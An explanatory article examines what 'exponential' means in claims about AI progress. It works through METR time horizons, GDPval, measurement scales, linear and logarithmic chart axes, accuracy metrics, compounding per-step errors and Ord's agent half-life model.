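# What "exponential" means in claims about AI capability: metrics, axes and costs

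## What does it mean to say that AI progress is exponential?

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, gains more each year than it did the year before. Researchers, company executives and journalists often say that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving exponentially. People use the claim in forecasts, where ten years of doubling gives a very different result from ten years of adding a fixed amount. But the same AI systems can appear to improve exponentially, steadily or slowly, depending on what someone measures, how they draw the chart, and whether they count the computing power, money and research effort behind each improvement.

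One well-known statement of the claim is "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", an essay published in September 2025 by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Schrittwieser compared people who doubt AI progress with people who looked at the low case counts of early 2020 and missed how quickly Covid-19 was spreading. He cited a finding by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, that the length of software task the best systems complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. METR calls this length, measured in the time a skilled human needs, the system's time horizon. Schrittwieser saw a similar trend in GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) that OpenAI had just released.

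OpenAI's own researchers described the GDPval results differently from Schrittwieser, who saw an exponential in them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by humans and by AI systems. The best system, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Across successive OpenAI models, performance rose "roughly linearly", that is, by a similar amount in equal periods. The win rate could not keep doubling for long, because one more doubling from 47.6% would take it almost to 100%. Resolving the disagreement requires asking what exactly is growing.

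### Doubling times

In symbols, a quantity y grows exponentially if

y = a · 2^(t/T)

where t is time, a is the value of y at the start (when t = 0) and T is the doubling time. Whenever t grows by T, the exponent grows by one and y doubles. Over any stretch of length d, y grows by the factor 2^(d/T), no matter when the stretch begins. That gives a simple test. Take readings at equal intervals and divide each by the one before; if the growth is exponential, the ratios come out equal, apart from noise. The test needs at least three readings, because a straight line fits any two points just as well as an exponential does.

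A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. A doubling time of 7 months gives about 3.3 times a year, and one of 3.6 months gives about 10 times. METR (2026) puts the doubling time over its whole series, which starts with models from 2019, at 196 days, and describes this as 7 months. But 196 days is closer to 6.4 months, which gives 3.6 times a year instead of 3.3. Over five years, that difference compounds to growth of about 640 times instead of about 380. *Exponentially counterintuitive* offers two shortcuts for mental arithmetic. Something that grows by x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. Ten doublings take almost six years at 7 months each, and three years at 3.6.

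The formula also turns a trend into a forecast. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates with new measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. To get from there to eight hours, the horizon has to double about 1.8 times. That takes 13 months at the slower pace and six and a half at the faster one. Schrittwieser expected systems that could work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, which lies between the two dates. (Strictly, a horizon of eight hours is something else: METR stresses that it measures how long the task takes a human, and not how long the AI can keep working.)

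An error in a affects such a forecast much less than an error in T. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The formula predicts this, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the ratios between them. At a 7-month doubling time, such an error moves any forecast date by only eight or nine months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the error would then vary with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

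### Exponential and merely fast

In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast". The table compares exponential growth with four other kinds of growth, all starting from 1. The linear and exponential columns follow a comparison in the review *Inference*.

| Period t | Linear: 1 + 10t | Power law: (1 + t)³ | Exponential: 2^t | S-curve with a ceiling of 200 | Faster than exponential: 2^(t²/10) |
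|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 27 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 41 | 125 | 16 | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 61 | 343 | 64 | 48.7 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 81 | 729 | 256 | 112.5 | 84.4 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,331 | 1,024 | 167.5 | 1,024 |
| Factor over the first two periods, then the last two | 21, then 1.2 | 27, then 1.8 | 4, then 4 | 3.9, then 1.5 | 1.3, then 12.1 |

The exponential column trails even the linear one until period 6 and does not overtake the power law until period 11. It is recognizable only from the bottom row. The column on the far right, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, is the lowest from period 2 to period 6. The S-curve starts out almost exponential and then levels off. The standard example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is an epidemic, in which case numbers level off once most people have caught the disease. In period 4 the S-curve is at 14.9 and the exponential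 is at 16, a gap that the noise in real measurements would easily hide. Unsurprisingly, researchers disagree about which column AI belongs in. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that METR's data fit exponential and faster-than-exponential growth equally well, while the conference paper *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fits an S-curve that is already past its steepest point.

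The loose sense misleads people when they reason from it as if it were the strict one. *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, a short polemic against this habit, points out that scientific progress is non-linear because breakthroughs come in surges, but that many non-linear functions are not exponential. Some writers are more careful, such as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who titled METR's November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That title makes a claim about speed without specifying the shape of the curve.

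### When ratios mean something

The test of equal ratios makes sense only when ratios have meaning, and on many scales they don't. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only order has meaning, so the places don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, equal differences also have meaning. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples have meaning too. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, warming from 10°C to 20°C is a rise from 283 to 293, or about 3.5%.

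Strictly speaking, exponential growth needs a ratio scale. Suppose a liquid warms from 1°C to 2°C, 4°C and 8°C in successive hours. The Celsius reading doubles every hour, but the Fahrenheit readings are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, which don't grow by a constant ratio. The rises in Fahrenheit do still double (1.8, 3.6, 7.2), so the warming is speeding up in any units. The temperature itself doubles every hour only in Celsius, because of where that scale's zero happens to be.

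Exam marks show, more or less, the order of the pupils, but not how much better one is than another. They look like a ratio scale, because a count of correct answers has a true zero and 6 correct answers are 50% more than 4. But the size of the lead depends on the questions, even when the pupils' ability stays the same. Suppose two pupils score 6 and 4 out of 10 in maths. Add five easy questions that both can answer, and the marks become 11 and 9, a lead of 22%. Add five hard ones that only the stronger pupil can answer instead, and they become 11 and 4, a lead of 175%. Most AI benchmarks are exams of this kind, so how large an improvement looks depends on which questions were chosen.

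### One ranking, three curves

Suppose five models come out a year apart and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test that establishes only their order. The score x rises linearly. If we report 2^x instead, the scores are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and progress is exponential, with a doubling time of one year. If we report log₂ x, the scores are 0, 1, 1.6, 2 and 2.3, and progress is slowing down, though all three scales rank the models identically.

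In general, if x = c + kt, then 2^x = 2^c · 2^(kt), which is the formula for exponential growth with a = 2^c and T = 1/k. The models keep the same ranking because 2^x is larger whenever x is larger. The choice of 2 is arbitrary, and a different base changes the pace of growth. With 4^x, the doubling time in the example falls to six months. So on a scale that only ranks models, "exponential" describes the arithmetic someone chose to apply, and it describes AI only once they have justified the scale.

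The same progress can be linear on one valid measure and exponential on another. In the Elo rating system for chess, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. A player who gains 120 points a year improves linearly in rating, while their odds against an opponent whose rating stays the same double every year. Odds have a true zero, so it is correct to say that they grow exponentially, but few people would say that the player becomes twice as good at chess each year.

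The time horizons of AI models have been doubling, while their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, have risen in something closer to a straight line. Minutes have a true zero, so "task length is growing exponentially" is a meaningful claim that anybody can check against the data. "Capability is growing exponentially" requires the further premise that a system which can do tasks twice as long is twice as capable, and the main disagreement is over that premise.

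A trend on a doubtful scale can still be useful. If the sixth model in the example scores 6 on one scale, it will score 64 on the other, and it will pass the same questions either way. A trend that has held for years may continue even if its units are rather arbitrary. But the scale matters for words such as "exponential", "accelerating", "slowing" and "halfway there", because they are all claims about the size of steps.

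### Five choices inside the claim

Anyone who calls AI progress exponential has made five choices, often without stating them: what to measure, what scale to measure it on, what to put on the horizontal axis, which systems and dates to include, and which resources to hold fixed.

Schrittwieser's essay draws on two different measures, neither of which covers AI capability as a whole. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several factors of ten. GDPval covers far more occupations, but each task comes with full instructions and allows a single attempt with no back-and-forth.

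The scales also differ, because a win rate can't exceed 100%, while a measure in minutes can double indefinitely. Patwardhan and colleagues claim that their measure has no upper limit because they could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models. The comparisons could then continue, but each new baseline would start a new scale, and joining the scales into one curve would require additional assumptions.

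The horizontal variable is usually time, but it need not be. *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress* maintains that language models improve logarithmically, since developers need vastly more training data for a modest gain. This can be true alongside Schrittwieser's claim, because it describes improvement relative to data, while his describes improvement over time. Suppose performance is x = k · log₂(D), where D is the amount of data. If developers double D every year, x rises by k every year, so x is logarithmic in data but linear in time, and 2^x is exponential in time. The same reasoning applies to training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. The paper also argues that if improvement were exponential, one extra text would make a model noticeably better. But if performance doubled with every trillion texts, improvement would be exponential and a single text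 would still improve the model by less than a trillionth.

Trend lines normally follow frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, and a line through the models that most people use could look different. Even for frontier models, METR warns readers not to treat its list as complete, and it names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement. The choice of starting date matters more. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that METR's doubling time of about seven months drops to as little as three when only models after 2024 are counted, which raises annual growth from a factor of about 3.3 to as much as 16.

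Running cost, which is what it costs to have a finished model do a task, can change a score even when the model stays the same. Patwardhan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and more effort gave better results. With GPT-5, they also wrote a prompt that told the model to check its own work, let it produce four attempts, and had a second copy of GPT-5 choose among them. The prompting alone raised its win rate by five percentage points. METR limits the text and time a model may use on each run, and checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. If developers or testers give each new model a bigger allowance than the last, part of the rise in scores comes from the extra spending, and a chart of scores against dates doesn't show how much.

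## How do linear and logarithmic axes change what a chart shows?

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 0 to 200 minutes is as long as the step from 200 to 400. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The same data can therefore look like a sudden surge on a linear axis and steady progress on a logarithmic one.

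### Five models on two charts

The table shows where five of METR's time horizons fall on each kind of vertical axis. The first four values come from METR's results of January 2026. GPT-5's value is higher than the 2 hours and 17 minutes quoted earlier, mainly because METR had changed its set of tasks. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a METR (2026) note on modelling assumptions. By then METR had corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high. METR has since added Claude Mythos Preview, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

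| Model and release | Time horizon (50%) | Height on a linear axis from 0 to 12 hours | Height on a logarithmic axis from 1 minute to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0.5% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 8% | 62% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 30% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes | 44% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 minutes | 100% | 100% |

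On the linear chart, GPT-4 is barely above zero and the rise seems to begin in 2025. More than half of the height comes from the last three months. The chart hides the earlier growth, even though the horizon grew 17-fold between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 12-fold in the year after that.

The apparent take-off on a linear axis results from where the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every T months, its value s months before the right-hand edge is 2^(−s/T) of its final height. The average doubling time from the first model in the table to the last is about 4.5 months, so everything more than 15 months before the edge lies in the bottom tenth of the chart, whatever year the chart is drawn. If the chart stopped at GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be at 28% of the chart's height instead of 8%, and the take-off would seem to come earlier.

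On the logarithmic chart, the points lie near a straight line. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, both explain that a straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth. The logarithmic chart also shows that growth sped up, which the linear chart can't show because both the slower and faster periods would curve upwards on it. The horizon doubled every five to six months before February 2025 and every three to four months afterwards, so a straight line drawn from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 on the logarithmic chart passes above the three models in between, by up to a factor of two.

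The starting value of the logarithmic chart is also arbitrary. It can't be zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches zero. Starting at 1 minute puts GPT-4 at 19% of the height, but starting at 1 second would put it at 50% and make the whole line look much flatter. The steepness of a line on a logarithmic chart therefore means little unless the reader checks the axis labels.

### Where the error goes

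In a post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gives the usual error as a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. For an estimate of y, a factor of two gives a range from y/2 to 2y, which is 1.5y wide and so grows in proportion to the estimate. The range is about 5 minutes wide for GPT-4 and 18 hours wide for a model with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours.

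METR's published ranges follow this pattern. GPT-4's range is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's is 170 to 729 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's range is about a hundred times as wide in minutes, but the two bars are equally long on a logarithmic axis because each range's top is 4.3 times its bottom. The logarithmic axis is fairer for judging how well METR knows the growth rate, but it makes an uncertainty of more than nine hours look no larger than one of five minutes.

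Claude Opus 4.6 is a harder case because its range, according to Lee, is 5 to 66 hours. On the linear chart in the table, the error bar would extend to more than five times the height of the page. If the true value were 5 hours, the horizon would have doubled about every five months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the recent bend would disappear. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That change lowers the point by 40% of the page's height on the linear chart but by only 8% on the logarithmic one, where a reader could easily overlook it. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly complains that, although the chart shows the trend over several years, its error bars are so wide that those of GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap.

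### Logarithms on the horizontal axis

Many AI charts have the logarithm on the other axis, with a test score going up the side and compute or cost along the bottom. A straight line then means

score = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the compute or the cost and b is the number of points gained each time C grows tenfold. To gain d points, a developer has to multiply C by 10^(d/b). If b is 10, going from 30% to 40% takes ten times the compute, and going from 30% to 60% takes a thousand times.

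OpenAI published the best-known charts of this kind in September 2024, when it introduced o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two charts that plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, against compute. One shows compute during training and the other shows compute while answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and accuracy climbs steadily in both charts. OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute.

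The horizontal axes have no numbers on them, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out b. But the text below the charts gives a rough idea of how much more computation a higher score takes. On the 2024 exams, o1 got 74% of the problems right with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, a gain of nine points for about 64 times as much computation. It reached 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts, but that is a different method, so the result doesn't belong on the same line.

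A chart's meaning also depends on which compute its axis includes. Epoch AI examined an OpenAI chart of AIME scores and concluded that the axis probably covered only the compute used to train the model to reason, not the much broader training that comes before. If the reasoning stage took 1% of all training compute, a tenfold increase in it would look like a big step on the chart but raise the total by only 9%.

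In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis make AI models look better than they should. A logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential growth look steady, whereas a logarithmic horizontal axis makes slow, expensive progress look steady. His main example was a chart of scores against cost per task on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems found hard. In tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, the released versions of OpenAI's o1 scored between 25% and 32%, and its next model, o3, scored between 76% and 88%. But the most expensive run of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest run of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3. On the chart's logarithmic axis, a factor of 1,000 is three steps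 to the right, each a factor of ten. On a linear axis from $0 to $3,000, a $3 run would be a thousandth of the way along.

The chart had no results for o1 and o3 at the same cost, so readers could not tell how much better o3 was for the same money. OpenAI had also trained o3, but not o1, on ARC-AGI puzzles beforehand. Ord recommends reading these charts horizontally, by choosing a score and comparing what each model costs to reach it. He estimated that the released version of o1 reached a given score for about a third of what the preview cost.

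A straight line on such a chart is also weak evidence of clever reasoning, because repeated attempts alone can produce one. Ord cites *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that let models try each problem up to thousands of times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Between about 20% and 80%, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This can happen if a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 tries, once in 100 and once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve roughly one more group, so the score rises by about the same amount each time until no problems remain.

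Ord calls these returns "disappointing". The arithmetic behind that is sound, since each equal gain multiplies the cost. Whether the gain justifies the cost depends on the value of the extra percentage points, and a test score is a poor measure of that value. Logarithmic returns also don't plateau, because a logarithm has no upper limit, although a test score does.

### Which curve becomes a straight line

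Each combination of axes turns a different kind of growth into a straight line.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Curve that looks straight | How to read it | Typical AI chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Linear: y = a + bx | Adding to x adds to y | Test score by date |
| Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential: y = a · b^x | Adding to x multiplies y | METR's time horizons by date |
| Linear | Logarithmic | Logarithmic: y = a + b · log x | Multiplying x adds to y | Score by compute or cost |
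| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Power law: y = a · x^k | Multiplying x multiplies y | Prediction error by training compute |

The second and fourth rows follow from taking logarithms of both sides. An exponential becomes log y = log a + x · log b, a straight line in x. A power law becomes log y = log a + k · log x, a straight line in log x with slope k. If k is 0.5, y doubles whenever x quadruples. Charts with one logarithmic axis are called semi-logarithmic, and those with two are called log-log.

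On a logarithmic chart like METR's, a line that flattens while still rising means that the growth rate is falling, even if each gain is larger than the last. The S-curve from the earlier comparison of growth types, with its ceiling of 200, shows this. Its gains over successive two-period steps are 2.9, 11, 33.8, 63.8 and 55, so on a linear chart it seems to speed up until period 8. It grows by factors of 3.9, 3.8, 3.3, 2.3 and 1.5 over the same steps, so on a logarithmic chart the bend is visible by period 6.

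Like exponential growth, a logarithmic axis requires a quantity with a true zero. If a capability index has an arbitrary zero, adding 100 to every score leaves the index just as valid but changes the shape of its line on a logarithmic axis.

### How well people read these charts

People usually guess too low when they continue an exponential curve in their heads. Psychologists have studied this exponential growth bias since the 1970s and found it in politicians as well as the general public. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested whether a logarithmic axis helps. In April 2020, they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Underestimation was worst on linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000 cases, which made the early growth look almost flat. With logarithmic axes,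 the estimates for the slowest epidemic were close to correct, and the range of the axis made no difference. The researchers had explained logarithmic scales to all the volunteers beforehand, which newspapers seldom do for their readers.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see Covid-19 deaths on a linear or a logarithmic chart, and asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more. Their regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. For a made-up infection, where nobody could rely on the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. Guessing would have done better than 10%, so most of the logarithmic group must have misread the chart in the same way, presumably by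 treating equal distances as equal numbers of deaths. More of the linear group also accurately forecast deaths a week ahead (41%, against 30%).

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that the two tasks needed different axes. They gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of imaginary case numbers in three countries:

| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
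|---|---|---|
| Read off a value halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic chart | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The linear axis was better for describing the data, and the logarithmic one was better for recognizing where the curve was going. But when students were asked to estimate the number of future cases, they guessed too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group in the American experiment also guessed too high. That makes sense, because a small misreading near the top of a logarithmic axis changes the estimate by a large number of cases.

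Despite their training in mathematics, the computer science students did no better than the foreign language students, although they gained more from a short lesson on the two scales. Menge and colleagues (2018), whose study Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite, found that professional ecologists also interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear.

It is less clear whether the axis changes which policies people support. Romano and colleagues report that it affected support for closing businesses and wearing masks, but simple comparisons between their two groups show almost no difference on either. The effects appear only after the researchers adjust for other answers, including how well people understood the chart, which the axis itself had affected. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’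 Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart, and found essentially no difference in support for confinement. More than half of the participants gave confinement the maximum score, which left little room for any chart to raise support.

None of these experiments used charts of AI progress, so applying them to METR's chart takes some guesswork, but its readers probably make the same mistakes. The logarithmic version should make it easier to see where the trend is heading. Readers are better off with the numbers themselves if they want to know how much longer this year's tasks are than last year's. A point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours on the logarithmic axis stands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, and many people will read it as more than 5 hours.

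## Is a gain of a few accuracy points large or small?

Many AI results are reported as accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right, and people usually compare two models by subtracting one accuracy from the other. By that method, a rise from 50% to 55% is as large as a rise from 90% to 95%, and five times as large as one from 98% to 99%. Other methods rank the three gains differently.

| Accuracy | Points gained | Increase in correct answers | Share of errors removed | Change in the odds of success |
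|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 10% | 1.2 times |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 5.6% | 50% | 2.1 times |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0 times |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. The rise from 98% to 99% is the smallest of the three in points and in correct answers, but it halves the errors and roughly doubles the odds, as does the rise from 90% to 95%.

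Engineers often count reliability in "nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. An accuracy of p is −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Each extra nine cuts errors by 90%, and halving the errors adds about 0.3 nines, whatever the starting accuracy.

Progress at the bottom of the scale, where almost every answer is wrong, barely changes the number of nines. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, shows progress at both ends. A rise from 1% to 2% multiplies the odds by the same factor as a rise from 98% to 99%. Equal steps in log-odds divide the errors by equal factors near 100% and multiply the successes by equal factors near 0%. This is one reason capability indexes such as the ECI are built on log-odds.

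On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its error rate is ¾ · (1 − k). Lucky guesses remove a quarter of the errors however much the model knows, so they don't change the percentage by which errors fall from one model to the next, but they do change how much the odds rise. A model that scores 50% knows a third of the answers and one that scores 55% knows 40%, so the odds of knowing an answer rise by a factor of 1.33, while the odds of getting it right rise by a factor of only 1.22.

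### Which comparison suits which use

For an autopilot, a gain in accuracy matters because of the errors it removes. If a landing system goes from landing safely 98% of the time to 99%, an airport with 1,000 landings a day has 10 crashes a day instead of 20. That is a large improvement, but neither version is safe enough to use. The share of errors removed measures how much safer the system has become, while whether it is safe enough depends on how many errors are left.

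Accuracy points are the better measure for a tool whose output somebody checks. Suppose a model drafts letters, each check takes five minutes, and each usable draft saves half an hour of writing. Per hundred letters, a rise from 50% to 55% saves another 150 minutes, as does a rise from 90% to 95%, while a rise from 98% to 99% saves only 30. However, at some accuracy the user may stop checking, which saves another 500 minutes per hundred letters, and from then on the tool is more like the autopilot.

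In a search for one rare discovery, such as a new proof or a promising drug, the number of successes matters. If the chance per attempt rises from 1% to 2%, the same number of attempts yields twice as many discoveries on average, even though the gain is only one point and removes about 1% of the errors. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 64%. This reasoning requires an easy way to recognize a success, because otherwise somebody may have to examine all 50 attempts to find it.

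In 2017, a blogger who tracked AI benchmarks reversed a judgement about image recognition after changing the measure of progress. The blogger had written that progress was slowing because accuracy was rising by fewer points each year, but came to prefer the negative logarithm of the error rate. Accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%, however quickly errors fall. If errors fall from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, for example, accuracy rises by 8 points, then 4, 2 and 1. On the new scale, results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, looked like a straight line. Results on six other image benchmarks also rose, with one possible exception, and some clearly followed a straight line.

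The blogger also inferred from the straight lines that returns to computing power were roughly constant, which doesn't follow. If computing power was growing exponentially, progress that was steady over time was only logarithmic in computing power.

### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks are another reason to look at errors. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with chance p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the first two right is p · p, and the chance of getting all of them right is

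P = pⁿ

If a model completes each step with probability p, the number of steps H that it completes half the time satisfies pᴴ = ½, so H = ln(½) / ln(p). When p is close to 1, H is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles H.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
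| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A half-point gain in per-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. A five-point gain, from 50% to 55%, extends it only from 1 step to about 1.2. High reliability over a long task requires much greater accuracy. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, a model can make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

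*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. The paper calculates that for task length to keep doubling from 1 step to 64, the accuracy of each step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The gain needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 points to about one point.

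This shows that the two trends are compatible, but task length will keep growing exponentially only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. That decline would also be exponential, and separate evidence is needed that it will continue.

The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first step right. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, whereas at a constant 99% accuracy per step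 that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary how many wrong answers it contained. When it contained no wrong answers, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers it contained, the more new mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Bigger models were just as prone to it, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not lose accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

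The researchers also measured how many steps of addition reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, these lengths would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. An ordinary test of single steps would need many thousands of questions to tell these models apart reliably.

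Adding up numbers is very different from most real work. Sinha and colleagues consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and they give a model no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake. Fixing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. If a model gets 99% of steps right and catches nine out of ten of its errors in time, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and it can complete tasks ten times as long.

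### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes in place of steps. He suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals METR's 50% time horizon. If the horizon is T, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). For example, an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

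The model gives the horizon for any other success rate q as T · ln(q) / ln(½). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the results are:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute |

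When the required success rate rises from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, the length of the tasks a model can complete at that rate falls by a factor of about ten. Making up for that takes 3.3 doublings, or almost two years if the length doubles every seven months.

The evidence for a constant failure rate was suggestive. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. He found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he didn't run a formal comparison.

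Humans did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. With a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, which gives 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12. (Ord's text has 12.5% and 6.25% for the last two, which contradicts his own rule and understates the gap.) People might be better at recovering from mistakes, or the data might combine skilled and less skilled people, with the skilled ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

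Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

P = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the task length, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

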